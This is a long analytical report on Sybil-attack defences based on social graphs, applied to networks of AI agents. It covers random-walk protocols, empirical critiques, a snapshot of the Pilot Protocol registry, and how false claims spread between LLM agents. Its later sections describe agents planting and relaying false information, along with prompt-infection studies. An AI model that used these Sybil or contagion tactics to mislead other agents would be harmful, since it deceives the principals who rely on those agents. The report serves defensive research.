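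The fakes therefore form a large cluster that a few links join to everyone else. The researchers argued that networks of honest people seldom have such bottlenecks. They used random walks because searching for the bottleneck directly would require a map of the whole graph, and finding the best place to cut is too slow on a large one. A random walk starts at one node and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link. After enough steps, its position no longer depends on where it started, and the number of steps this takes is the graph's mixing time. If honest users are well connected, the mixing time is short, and a short walk from an honest user will rarely cross one of the few attack links.

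An attacker could build a cluster with the same size and shape as the honest network, so finding a bottleneck between the two is not enough to tell which is fake. Yu explains in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that an honest user doing the checking can tell them apart by treating their own side as the honest one. A symmetric reputation system, the kind Cheng and Friedman proved vulnerable, has no particular user's position to start from.

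The approach depends on attack links being scarce and honest users being well connected. Al-Ameen and Wright (2014) write in *iPersea* that real social networks do not reliably meet either condition.

### SybilGuard: long routes that cross

SybilGuard lets one node, the verifier, decide whether to accept another, the suspect. It uses a restricted kind of random walk called a random route:

1. **Pair the links.** Each node randomly matches every incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps the matching. Two routes that arrive by the same link therefore always leave by the same link.
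2. **Register.** Each node sends its public key along a route of *w* steps through each of its links. Every node on the way records the key and the number of steps it has travelled.
3. **Compare.** The suspect sends the verifier a list of the nodes on its routes, and the verifier looks for nodes that are also on its own.
4. **Ask the witness.** Where two routes cross, the verifier asks the node at the crossing whether it has the suspect's key on record. If it does, that route of the verifier's accepts the suspect.
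5. **Take a majority.** The verifier accepts the suspect if at least half of its routes do.

Routes from two honest nodes are likely to cross for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Two random samples of 1,000 nodes from a network of a million have a 63% chance of overlapping, and two samples of 2,000 have a 98% chance. In a network of *n* honest nodes, each sample needs about √*n* nodes for a good chance of overlap. Neighbouring nodes on a route are not independent samples, so the routes have to be longer, on the order of √*n* log *n* steps. In a simulated network of a million nodes, 1,906 steps were enough for 95% of pairs of single routes to cross.

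A fake's route must pass through an attack link before it can cross a verifier's route in the honest part of the network. Because nodes keep their links paired, all routes that enter by the same attack link follow the same path from there. They differ only in how many steps they have taken, and each node on the path keeps only one key for each possible number of steps. An attacker can therefore get at most *w* fakes accepted through one attack link, and at most *g* × *w* through *g* attack links, however many fakes it creates.

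That limit is loose when *w* is about 2,000. With 2,500 attack links in the simulation, 99.8% of honest nodes still had most of their routes entirely among honest nodes, so the limit held for them. But it still allows 2,500 × 1,906, or nearly 4.8 million, fakes in a network with a million honest users. An attacker would need about 500 attack links for the accepted fakes to match the honest users in number.

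### SybilLimit: short routes and their last links

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long routes with many short ones. Each node sends out on the order of √*m* routes, where *m* is the number of links among honest nodes. Each route is as long as the mixing time, which the researchers put at 10 to 20 steps in three real networks with up to nearly a million members. Nodes pair their links afresh for each round of routes, and each node registers its key only at the last link of a route, called its tail.

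A suspect has to pass two checks to be accepted. First, it must share a tail with the verifier and have its key on record there. Second, the number of suspects the verifier has already accepted through that tail must not be well above the average for its tails. The second check is necessary because a node that sends out thousands of routes will probably send a few into the attacker's cluster, where the attacker can make them match any number of fakes. With the check, the attacker can get only a limited share of fakes accepted through each tail it controls.

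A rough calculation shows why short routes help so much. A network with 5 million honest links has 10 million possible tails, because each link has two directions. If every node sends out 3,162 routes of 20 steps, an attacker with one attack link can register keys at no more than 20 tails per round, or about 63,000 over all the rounds. The verifier's 3,162 tails are spread evenly over the 10 million, so the expected number of matches is 63,240 × 3,162 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 20. An honest suspect would share one tail with the verifier on average and have a 63% chance of sharing at least one. A working system needs more routes than this to accept most honest nodes, and the extra routes let in more fakes.

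The number of fakes per attack link therefore grows with route length, which is of the order of log *n* if the mixing time is also of that order. When a network grows from 10,000 nodes to a million, √*n* log *n* increases 15-fold, while log *n* increases by half. The table compares the two protocols, with figures for a million honest nodes.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack link, as the network grows | Order of √*n* log *n* | Order of log *n* |
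| Fakes accepted per attack link, in simulation | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack links beyond which the limit no longer holds | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack links needed for fakes to match honest nodes | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

SybilLimit rejects some honest nodes and accepts some fakes. Yu reports that, on several social networks with 100,000 to a million honest members, it accepted about 95% of honest nodes and 10 to 20 fakes per attack link. Its guarantee also excludes a small share of honest nodes, mostly those close to attack links. If nine of a node's ten contacts are fakes, the attacker's cluster looks like the node's own community.

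No method based on mixing time can keep out every fake identity, because an attacker who adds only a few behind each attack link hardly changes the mixing time. The graph then looks like one that has gained a few honest members. Yu and colleagues proved that SybilLimit comes within a factor of log *n* of the best possible result for such methods.

The limit is also a multiple of the number of attack links, which nobody running the protocol knows. A marketplace could learn from SybilLimit that it has accepted about ten fakes per attack link, but not whether it has three attack links or 3,000. It would have to estimate that number from other evidence, such as past fraud cases.

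### How often a walk reaches the attacker

Both protocols work badly when too many routes cross into the attacker's cluster. A short calculation gives an upper bound on how often an ordinary random walk crosses. Suppose *m* links join honest nodes to one another and *g* attack links join honest nodes to fakes. Each honest link has two ends at honest nodes and each attack link has one, so honest nodes have 2*m* + *g* link ends in total.

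The walk starts at an honest node, chosen with probability proportional to its number of links. Its first step is equally likely to follow any of the 2*m* + *g* link ends at honest nodes, so it crosses an attack link with probability *g*/(2*m* + *g*). The chance of first crossing at any given later step is no higher, because some walks have already left. The probability of leaving the honest region within *w* steps is therefore at most *wg*/(2*m* + *g*).

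With 5 million honest links and 1,000 attack links, the probability that a 20-step walk crosses an attack link is at most 20 × 1,000 ÷ 10,001,000, or about 0.002. The table also includes larger attacks and a walk as long as SybilGuard's routes.

| Attack links | 20 steps | 1,906 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | No useful limit |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | No useful limit |

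The SybilGuard paper gives a simpler limit, *gw*/*n*, for a walk that starts at an honest node chosen uniformly at random. For a million honest nodes, 1,000 attack links and 20 steps, the limit is 0.02, ten times the figure in the table, but calculating it doesn't require the total number of links.

Neither formula depends on the number of fakes, so an attacker with 1,000 attack links cannot catch more walks by expanding from 1,000 fakes to a million.

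A marketplace could use this to choose 50 agents to judge a dispute. It would start 50 walks and appoint the agents where they end. If each walk has a 0.002 probability of leaving the honest region, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one does. If the probability is 0.2, the attacker could expect to control about ten of the 50 judges, which is well short of a majority but might decide a close case. These figures are averages, and a marketplace that started every walk from the same agent could do much worse. If one of that agent's ten links were an attack link, a tenth of the walks would leave at the first step.

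### SumUp: one vote per attack link

Ten fakes per attack link may be tolerable in a storage network, but in a vote they add ten votes. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, which reduces this to about one fake vote per attack link. Each vote travels through the trust graph to a trusted vote collector and uses up one unit of capacity on every link along the way. If each link can carry one vote, 1,000 fakes behind a single attack link can deliver only one vote.

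If every link carried only one vote, a collector with ten links could receive only ten votes in total, so SumUp adds capacity close to the collector. The collector sends out tickets, roughly one for each vote it expects. Each node keeps one ticket and passes the rest outward, and every ticket that crosses a link lets that link carry one more vote. The tickets soon run out, so links farther away still carry one vote each.

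In tests on social networks that included YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. It collected, on average, no more than one bogus vote per attack link. An attacker close to the collector can get more bogus votes through, because the links there have more capacity. When the collector reports votes as bad, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried them and eventually removes those links.

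An agent marketplace could act as SumUp's collector. SumUp seems most useful where the marketplace cannot check identities, because a marketplace that everyone trusts could instead verify principals and count one vote for each.

### When fakes defeat an allowlist

SybilGuard is meant to let honest users accept strangers. It argues that a system in which nodes accept only friends would have little practical use, because people have few friends compared with the size of a large network. Many agents do not need to accept strangers. If a purchasing agent accepts messages only from eight named suppliers, checks their keys and takes no referrals, an attacker who creates 1,000 new identities cannot get access with any of them. Yu describes older systems, such as airline reservation networks, that were closed in much the same way, because an administrator had to add each new computer. Sybil attacks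 became a problem when systems opened to anyone on the internet.

Most allowlists change, however, and fakes become useful once newcomers can join without someone checking who is behind them. An automatic rule, such as Pilot Protocol's option to approve any request whose justification matches a pattern, admits each additional fake as easily as the first. Manual approval is also vulnerable. OpenClaw holds at most three pending requests per channel, so three fakes that keep applying might crowd out genuine newcomers.

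Referrals fail in the way Douceur described. If the purchasing agent accepts anyone whom one existing contact recommends, a single dishonest supplier can bring in all 1,000 fakes. Limiting each contact to three recommendations is weaker than it looks, because the newcomers can make recommendations too. The supplier could add 3 fakes, then 9, then 27, or 39 in total after three rounds.

Tickets like SumUp's would prevent this. The purchasing agent could give each contact ten tickets, take one back for each newcomer, and let newcomers pass on only the tickets they had received. The dishonest supplier could then add at most ten fakes, however it arranged them. Gatekeeper, a later protocol that Yu describes, also uses tickets to admit nodes. It sends them out from several randomly chosen starting points, and a newcomer must receive tickets from enough of those points.

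Al-Ameen and Wright's iPersea records who invited whom. Every newcomer gets a block of addresses from its inviter and can give its own guests only part of that block, so an attacker's fakes end up in the same region. Inviters secretly test their guests with what look like ordinary requests. Other nodes then avoid any guest that fails, along with every node it has invited, directly or indirectly. In a simulation based on Facebook data, 93.6% of searches succeeded even with as many attack links as honest nodes.

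In the simulation, attackers invited only other attackers and misbehaved whenever they could. A dishonest supplier might also introduce honest firms, which would lose access along with the supplier. Fake identities that behaved well until a valuable order arrived would pass the tests.

Fakes also matter wherever someone counts identities. Mohaisen and Kim (2013) observe in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that no more than about 1% of users vote on even popular items in recommendation systems, so an attacker can win if the number of fakes is slightly more than 1% of the number of honest members. In a marketplace with a million honest agents, that is just over 10,000 fakes. At the rates found in the simulations, that many fakes would require five or six attack links under SybilGuard, about 1,000 under SybilLimit and about 10,000 under SumUp.

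A test that keeps fakes to a small fraction of a million-agent network does little to protect a single agent that a few dozen fakes can harm. If the professor's agent took questions from anyone SybilLimit accepted, three attack links with about ten fakes each would supply the 27 contacts needed to check the whole week.

An allowlist also gives less protection when strangers relay the messages. Mohaisen and Kim point out that in an anonymity network such as Tor, an attacker who controls two relays on a route can in theory identify both the sender and the receiver. If fakes make up 10% of the relays and users choose relays at random, the attacker controls the relays at both ends of about 1% of routes. An agent that used 100 routes would have a 63% chance of using at least one such route. On Freenet's darknet, a request always goes to a friend first, but nodes farther along may be fakes that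 discard it. Pilot's agents avoid this problem because they do not relay one another's messages.

Graph tests also have difficulty with agents because they assume each honest user has one identity. An honest courier firm might have 1,000 agents that mostly communicate with one another and have only 20 links to other firms. In the graph, the firm would look just like an attacker's cluster. At about ten identities per link, SybilLimit might accept only 200 of its agents.

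Treating each principal as one node would solve this, but someone would first have to do the identity checks that supporters of open contact propose. A trust graph could then help decide which principals to accept.

### Clones in the trust graph

A clone holds the same key as the original agent, so it adds neither a node nor a link to the trust graph. If a supplier runs 500 copies of its approved sales agent under one key, the graph doesn't change, and SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SumUp would all give the same results as with one copy. SybilLimit describes a similar case, in which one fake identity gives its secret link key to another. The honest node at the other end still treats all the messages as coming through the original link.

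This is the right result in a vote, where the 500 clones count once. But the supplier's copies could still negotiate with 500 customers at the same time and promise each of them the last item in stock, while every customer sees one familiar contact. Limits on the number of messages or the total value of orders under one key would help, but only if the customers shared their records or a marketplace tracked the totals for them.

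A stolen key is more dangerous, because the thief also gains the trust the original agent has earned. If that agent has 30 links to honest nodes, the thief can use all 30 without persuading anyone. SybilGuard suggested a cap of about 30 links per user to limit this damage. The paper also acknowledged that its protocol works better against malicious users, who have to make friends first, than against honest users whose computers an attacker has taken over.

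Finding clones requires evidence from outside the graph, such as the same key in use on two machines at once. A company that runs one agent on several servers would produce the same evidence, so each server may need its own key, registered to the same principal. The company could then cancel a stolen key without cutting off the other servers. If the servers shared one key, replacing it would cut off the thief, but also every legitimate copy until the company had installed the new key and its contacts had accepted it.

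## Whether trust links stay scarce in practice

The graph defences work only if attack links are scarce and honest nodes are well connected. In 2010 and 2011, four groups of researchers tested these assumptions on real social networks, and neither held up well. An early map of the trust links between agents on Pilot Protocol raises the same doubts, and scripts may also have approved many of those links.

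### How long random walks take to mix

SybilLimit's designers put the mixing time of large social networks at 10 to 20 steps. Their protocol had worked in tests with walks of about that length, but they had not measured the mixing time itself. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured it for 15 networks in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, from a network of 4,158 physicists who had written papers together to one of more than a million YouTube users.

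The influence of a walk's starting point fades gradually, so the researchers had to decide how much of it to tolerate. Their main results use a gap of 0.1, which means that for any group of nodes, the chance that the walk is in that group is within 10 percentage points of its long-run value. SybilLimit's proofs assume a far smaller gap, about one in a million for a network of a million nodes.

The minimum number of steps depends on μ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of probabilities for a single step. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 when a network has bottlenecks:

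minimum steps = μ ÷ (2 × (1 − μ)) × ln(1 ÷ (2 × gap))

In a network of 8,638 physicists, μ was 0.99688, so a gap of 0.1 requires at least 257 steps. In a network of 7,066 Wikipedia users linked by votes, μ was 0.899, so the minimum is 7 steps. Mohaisen and colleagues report minimums of 200 to 400 steps for several small networks in which people knew one another, and 1,500 to 2,500 for the blogging site LiveJournal.

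These figures describe the worst starting points, because the mixing time is defined as the time the slowest one needs. Walks from most users mixed faster, but for most of them 10 or 15 steps were still too few.

Longer walks weaken SybilLimit in two ways. Each attack link lets in roughly as many fakes as a walk has steps, and the guarantee holds only while there are fewer attack links than honest nodes divided by steps. For a million honest nodes, that gives:

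| Steps per walk | Fakes accepted per attack link | Attack links the guarantee can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 300 | 3,333 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

With random walks of 2,000 steps, SybilLimit would admit about as many fake identities per attack link as SybilGuard. Its operators could keep the walks short, but SybilLimit would then reject honest users in poorly connected parts of the network.

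The earlier experiments had looked better partly because SybilLimit's designers first removed users with few links. Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to a network of computer scientists. Removing everyone with fewer than five co-authors cut the gap after 100 steps from about 0.2 to 0.03, but it also cut the network from 614,981 people to 145,497. A service that did this would turn away about three quarters of its applicants.

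The assumptions that trust links are scarce and that the network is well connected seem to conflict. Random walks mixed slowly in networks of co-authors, where a link takes months of joint work and would be hard for an attacker to get, and faster on sites like Facebook, where a link takes one click. A designer who wants scarce links may therefore have to accept a badly connected network.

### Why the defences mistake honest strangers for fakes

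*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) explains why bottlenecks between honest users cause so much trouble. It compares SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a fourth defence, SybilInfer, which uses random walks to estimate the probability that each node is honest. All four in effect rank nodes by how well they connect to a trusted starting node, then treat those below a cutoff as fake.

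On a test network of two communities with 256 members each, the four rankings had little in common except that each put the starting node's own community first. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected fakes about as well as the specialised defences. All of these methods find outsiders, including honest members of other communities.

To test how much this matters, the researchers took 512 honest nodes and rearranged their links, a few at a time, until only five links joined one half of the network to the other. At each stage they attached 256 fakes through 40 attack links. They scored each defence by the chance that it ranked a random fake below a random honest node, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. As the two halves separated, every defence fell close to 0.5. This is unsurprising, because by the end the fakes had eight times as many links to honest nodes as the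 two honest halves had to each other.

In eight real networks, too, the defences tended to be less accurate where communities were stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. An attacker who chose links carefully did even better. On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, fake identities that linked to people close to the starting node ranked above honest students.

Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving the defences more information, such as one known honest node in each community. An agent marketplace could do this by verifying one company in each industry and starting walks from all of them. The marketplace would still have to identify every community, and any it missed would look like an attacker's cluster.

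### Fake accounts on Renren and Twitter

These two studies either added artificial attackers to real networks or included no attackers. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) used data on real attackers from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. The researchers worked with Renren and had access to its internal records. By February 2011 Renren had banned about 660,000 fake accounts, over 100,000 of them with the help of the researchers' detector.

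Few of these fakes formed the clusters that the graph defences look for. About 80% had no link to any other fake. Most of the rest belonged to a single group of 63,541, which had 134,941 links among its members and 9,848,881 links to normal users (attack links), an average of about 155 per fake. At ten fakes per attack link, SybilLimit would have allowed up to 98 million fakes, so it would have given Renren no protection.

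Even the links between fakes were mostly accidental. Attackers used commercial software, one version of which cost $37, to find popular users and send them friend requests. Successful fakes became popular, so the software sometimes targeted them too, and fakes accepted almost every request they received. These links appeared at random points in each account's life, whereas attackers building a cluster on purpose would probably have linked the fakes first.

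In a sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 normal accounts, users accepted 26% of the fake accounts' requests and 79% of the normal accounts' requests. The attackers still succeeded because requests took little effort to send and they sent a great many.

Yang and colleagues used this behaviour to detect fake accounts, with a simple rule based on how many requests an account sent, how many were accepted and how many of its friends knew one another. On the sample, the rule caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal users. However, Renren had already caught those fakes by other means, so the rule may do worse against more careful attackers.

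Twitter had a similar problem. In *SybilFrame*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2015) studied a network of over 20 million accounts, treating about 145,000 that Twitter had suspended as the fakes. The fakes had more than 18 million attack links. A leading method that used only the graph labelled every account as fake. SybilFrame's method combined the graph with information about individual accounts and links, and caught 51% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 4.2% of honest accounts.

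They describe this as 95.4% accuracy, but honest accounts vastly outnumbered fakes, so the method would have flagged over 800,000 honest accounts to catch about 74,000 fakes, roughly eleven for every fake caught. It would be much more useful for choosing which accounts a person should check first. Of the 100 accounts it ranked as most suspicious, Twitter had already suspended 71, and the researchers judged that another 24 were probably malicious.

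### How many Facebook users befriended a bot

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues directly measured how hard it is to get an attack link. In 2011 they ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks, each controlled by software that posted random quotations and sent friend requests. They limited each account to 25 requests a day to avoid triggering Facebook's tests for automated behaviour.

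The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 1,921 (54.6%) accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching about 80% for users who shared at least eleven with the bot. Each attack link therefore made the next one easier to get, whereas the graph defences rely on attack links being hard to get.

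Facebook blocked only 20 of the bots, all after users had reported them as spam. In an earlier trial it had blocked 14 of 15. The researchers think the later bots were blocked less often because they posted updates and at first befriended one another, which made them look like real people.

The table compares the three networks.

| Network | Fakes | Attack links | Attack links per fake |
|---|---|---|---|
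| Renren, largest group of fakes (Yang and colleagues) | 63,541 | 9,848,881 | 155 |
| Twitter (Gao and colleagues) | About 145,000 | Over 18 million | About 124 |
| Facebook experiment (Boshmaf and colleagues) | 102 | 2,897 | 28 |

Boshmaf and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on Facebook's graph to detect fakes. A defender of SybilLimit could object that a Facebook friendship is the wrong kind of link. Mohaisen and Kim point out that the defences assume links closer to face-to-face acquaintance, and SybilGuard had two users agree on a secret key outside the network. None of these experiments tested such links.

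The objection is fair, but links at work may not be much harder to get. *The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) describes a 2013 experiment in which bots targeted particular employees of chosen organisations and befriended 50% to 70% of them.

### Judging only the neighbourhood

*The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), accepts most of this criticism but tries to save part of the approach. It first shows how much depends on how often honest users accept links from fake identities. In its model, an attacker uses fake identities to build an exact copy of the honest network, then attempts as many links to honest users as those users have among themselves.

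The researchers measured the worst bottleneck in the combined network by its conductance, which is low when some large group has few links to the outside. A Facebook network of 63,392 people had an estimated conductance of 0.020 before the attack. If honest users accepted 1% of requests, the attacker got 8,119 links and conductance fell to 0.005, so a defence could detect the bottleneck. If they accepted 10%, the attacker got 81,434 links and conductance returned to 0.020. In the Facebook experiment, even complete strangers accepted requests at nearly twice the 10% rate.

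Alvisi and colleagues also agree that honest users form many close communities with few links between them. They therefore propose that each node rank the others by how much it can trust them and accept as many from the top of the list as it needs, rather than try to judge the whole network. The node could compute this ranking with a random walk that keeps returning to its starting point and so spends most of its time nearby. Short walks mix much better inside one community than across the whole graph, and the computation needed depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network.

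This is a sensible goal for many agents. A retailer's purchasing agent that needs 50 trustworthy suppliers does not need to assess a million others. But the method favours firms that the retailer's contacts already deal with, so it would do little to help find a cheaper supplier in another country. It is also vulnerable to attackers who link to nodes close to the one doing the ranking.

It also does not stop crude attacks like those on Renren. Alvisi and colleagues warn that even the most advanced graph defences cannot stop such attacks by themselves, and recommend using simple checks to catch them first.

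### A map of 626 agents

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* gives a first look at the same questions for agents, using a snapshot of Pilot Protocol's registry statistics from 11 February 2026. Pilot's developer, whose company operates the network, wrote the study. The network had 626 agents and 1,567 trust links between different agents, so each agent had about five contacts on average. The best-connected agent had 39.

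The graph had 104 separate components, the largest of which contained 412 agents. The study also lists a component of 36, 22 pairs, four trios and 66 agents with no link to any other agent. With the largest component, these add up to 94 components and 570 agents, so the list apparently leaves out ten components with a total of 56 agents.

A random walk cannot leave the component it starts in, so an agent in the largest component that used SybilGuard or SybilLimit to decide whom to accept would reject the 214 agents outside it, honest or not. An agent in a two-agent component would accept at most one other. Even a perfect defence of this kind would let only about 44% of all possible pairs of agents accept each other. Researchers who study networks of people tend to avoid this problem. Mohaisen and colleagues, for example, measured only the largest component of each network, because a disconnected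 graph has no mixing time.

The gaps may close as the network grows, and the study calls them a sign of early growth. But some may come from the design. If a manufacturer's agent needs to reach only one supplier's agent, the two will form a pair, and Pilot will have worked as intended. A company that keeps its contact lists short for safety makes the graph less connected, and so less useful for detecting fakes.

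The largest component may not be well connected either. In the network as a whole, two contacts of the same agent were far more likely to be linked than in a random network with as many links, which suggests close communities of the kind that cause the defences to make errors. The study did not measure the mixing time. If it were 10 steps, SybilLimit's guarantee for 412 honest agents would hold for up to about 41 attack links. At 50 steps, the limit would be only eight, and a single popular agent could have that many.

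### Signs of scripted approval

Two patterns in the data cast doubt on the study's claim that the agents chose these links freely. The study says that most of them were OpenClaw agents that found Pilot, installed it and decided whom to trust without human direction.

Of the 626 agents, 401 (64%) had a trust link to themselves. Such a link does nothing, because an agent can always reach itself. The study suggests that agents may have been testing the approval process, that the link may signal readiness, or that a set-up script may have approved a whole list of agents that included the one running it. The script seems the most natural explanation. If 20 agents each run a script that requests a link to all 20 on a list, every request between two of them has a matching one in the other direction. Pilot approves matching requests automatically, so the scripts would create 190 links between agents,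 and possibly 20 self-links, without anyone considering a request.

Many links also joined agents with neighbouring addresses. The registry assigns addresses in order, so these agents had registered at about the same time. One operator who started a batch of agents and linked them together would produce this pattern. The study compares it to people making friends with those who live nearby, but agents have no neighbourhood in which to meet, and Pilot's registry does not let them list one another.

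Several of the ten best-connected agents also have addresses that are close together. Converted to ordinary numbers, three of the addresses are 999, 1,000 and 1,001, and two others are 859 and 861. It is more likely that one party set up the first three agents together than that three strangers' agents registered one after another and all became popular.

None of this proves that scripts made most of the links. The study gives examples of links between neighbouring addresses but no count, and an honest company could also use a script to link its own agents. The data cannot resolve this because the registry records agents but not their principals. The study also reports that some people deployed agents by hand for tests or research. Its data cannot distinguish these agents from the rest, so it cannot support the claim that most agents joined on their own.

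The doubt matters because graph defences treat a link as evidence that someone judged the party at the other end. If one principal's script made 190 links among its own agents, those links would be evidence only that the script ran. They would also make the agents look like a close community, so a defence that started from one of the agents would rank the others highest.

### Many agents behind one person

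Figures from Reid and colleagues imply about 88 agents per principal on Moltbook, the social network for agents. At the same ratio, Pilot's 626 agents would belong to about seven principals. The two networks serve different purposes, so this is only an illustration, but nothing in the snapshot rules it out.

The average may also hide large differences between owners. If 16,000 of Moltbook's 17,000 owners ran one agent each, the other 1,000 would have to run nearly 1,500 each, which would be almost all the agents on the site.

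Running many agents is not in itself an attack. Viswanath and colleagues made this point about people, who may keep one account for coworkers and another for family, or post videos under a pseudonym. They argue that systems should focus on what people do with extra identities, not on the identities themselves. The case is stronger for agents, because banning the use of several would make them less safe. Someone might reasonably use one agent for email, another for travel and a third for invoices, so that a mistake or a break-in affects only one of them.

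A defence that looks for clusters cannot distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones, because the agents and their links could be identical in both cases. For example, a principal's 88 agents could each post a different recipe, which is harmless, or they could all praise the same recipe under different names, in which case readers may think it is popular.

In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues distinguish systems that try to detect fake identities from systems that tolerate them by ensuring that extra identities bring no extra benefit. SumUp tolerates them. Tolerance seems to suit agents better, because a marketplace that counts votes per principal does not have to decide whether a principal with 88 agents is suspicious.

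### What an attack link costs

The experiments on people suggest that links are scarce only when they take effort to get. On Renren and Facebook, requests took almost no effort to send and a moment to accept. Automatic approval rules like Pilot's make both steps even easier.

The Pilot snapshot cannot show how careful agents are, because it records only existing links, not refused requests. Researchers could measure this by adapting the Facebook experiment. They would send requests to a random sample of agents whose operators had agreed to take part, then to the contacts of those that accepted, varying the justification and the number of shared contacts. If acceptance rose with the number of shared contacts as steeply as it did on Facebook, a rule such as "approve anyone whom three of our contacts trust" would be dangerous, because once an attacker had won the trust of three agents by other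 means, every agent that followed the rule and had those three as contacts would approve the attacker.

Human review makes attack links harder to get, though perhaps not by much. If reviewers accept strangers' requests as often as Facebook users did, an attacker who wants 100 links would need to send about 520 requests, of which about 420 would be refused. Pilot's registry relays requests, so its operator could notice an agent that most others turn down, much as Renren did. But if the attacker spread the requests over 100 agents, each would send about five and receive about four refusals, which could happen to any newcomer. To see the attack, the operator would have to add up the refusals for each principal, which requires knowing who runs each agent.

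## How far fewer links slow harmful messages

An attacker with only a few attack links may still reach many agents if honest agents pass on its messages. Pilot Protocol's developer argues that a captured agent can reach only its own contacts, but those contacts have their own contacts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the idea that fewer links slow harmful messages. They also suggest that a few well-connected agents can cancel the benefit, and that a stubborn minority may sway a sparse network more easily than a dense one.

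### How a harmful message spreads

A language model bases each reply on the text it has received, including messages from other agents. Suppose a supplier's agent falsely tells a retailer's agent that the manufacturer has recalled a brand of heater. The retailer's agent cancels its order and mentions the recall to a delivery firm's agent, which tells a warehouse's agent. Every link in this chain is approved, and only the first agent did anything wrong. A harmful instruction can travel the same way if agents follow it and repeat it.

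In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if it states the claim or relies on it. The retailer's agent therefore adopted the claim when it cancelled the order, and cancelling would have counted even if the agent had never mentioned a recall. Agents also rephrase what they read, so a filter that searches for the original wording may miss later versions.

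Researchers began to study this kind of spread among language-model agents in 2024, with the papers *Agent Smith*, *Prompt Infection* and *NetSafe*. A 2026 survey, *LLM agents security duality*, warns that one agent's error can mislead a whole network, which is then hard to restore.

### The threshold for spread

Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, solved a similar problem for diseases on random networks, in which each node has a given number of links but chance decides which nodes they join. Suppose each link passes the message on with probability *p*. An agent that receives the message can spread it only through its remaining links, excluding the one the message came through. If *p* times the average number of these remaining links is below one, each agent passes the message to fewer than one other on average, and the spread dies out. If the product is above one, the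 message may reach a large part of the network.

The average has to give more weight to well-connected agents, because messages reach them more often. An agent with 22 links is eleven times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as an agent with two. Newman's formula allows for this, with *k* as an agent's number of links:

threshold for *p* = (sum of *k* over all agents) ÷ (sum of *k* × (*k* − 1) over all agents)

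The table applies the formula to three networks of 100 agents. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only for very large random networks.

| Network | Average links | Average further links | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has 3 links | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 95 agents have 2 links and 5 hubs have 22 | 3 | 8.3 | 0.12 |
| Full mesh, with every agent linked to every other | 99 | 98 | 0.01 |

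The first two networks both have 150 links. A message with a *p* of 0.2 would die out in the first, where 0.2 × 2 is 0.4, but could spread widely in the second, where 0.2 × 8.3 is about 1.7. Once the message reaches a hub, it has 21 more chances to spread. Limiting each agent's contacts would therefore slow harmful messages more than keeping the average number of contacts low.

Checking the hubs' messages would help even more. If the five hubs never passed the message on, the average number of further links that could carry it would fall from 8.3 to 0.63. The message would then die out even if the other 95 agents repeated everything they received. An organisation that can check only a few agents should probably start with the best-connected ones.

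*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, which drew on data about real computer viruses, found that the threshold disappears in networks where a few nodes have an enormous number of links, so infections can persist at any rate of spread. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, explains that this happens when the variation in the number of links per node has no upper limit. A real network of agents is finite, so it always has some threshold, but the threshold falls as the most connected nodes gain links.

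If every agent on Pilot had the average number of contacts, about five, the threshold would be 0.25. The number of contacts varies widely between agents, so the formula must give a lower threshold. But the formula ignores that Pilot's agents tend to form close groups, which would slow the spread because many messages would go to agents that had already received them.

Messages below the threshold can still do damage. In a large network where every agent has three links, a message reaches 1 + 3*p* ÷ (1 − 2*p*) agents on average, including the first. That is 2.5 agents when *p* is 0.25, 7 when it is 0.4 and 14.5 when it is 0.45.

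### Experiments with six agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested the effect of extra links directly in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They ran six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each copy had its own source of information, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers planted a false answer in one copy, which passed it to its neighbours as a report with a stated reliability of 80%. They followed 12 of the questions until the spread stopped.

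| Links per agent | Neighbours that accepted the false answer | Share of the other five agents eventually misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of the neighbours accepted the false answer however many links there were, so extra links only gave it more chances to be accepted. The total number of acceptances levelled off because the model always accepted the answer from whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Only two of the six copies had a source below 80%, and with four links each the false answer was already reaching every copy that would accept it. Niu and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the model follows instructions, not of how easily agents believe false claims.

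*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) used a more natural task. Six agents, built on three models, discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while an attacker introduced false claims. Jamshidi ran each setting 100 times and calculated a reproduction number, which estimates how many further false claims each false claim produces. If the number is below one, false claims fade.

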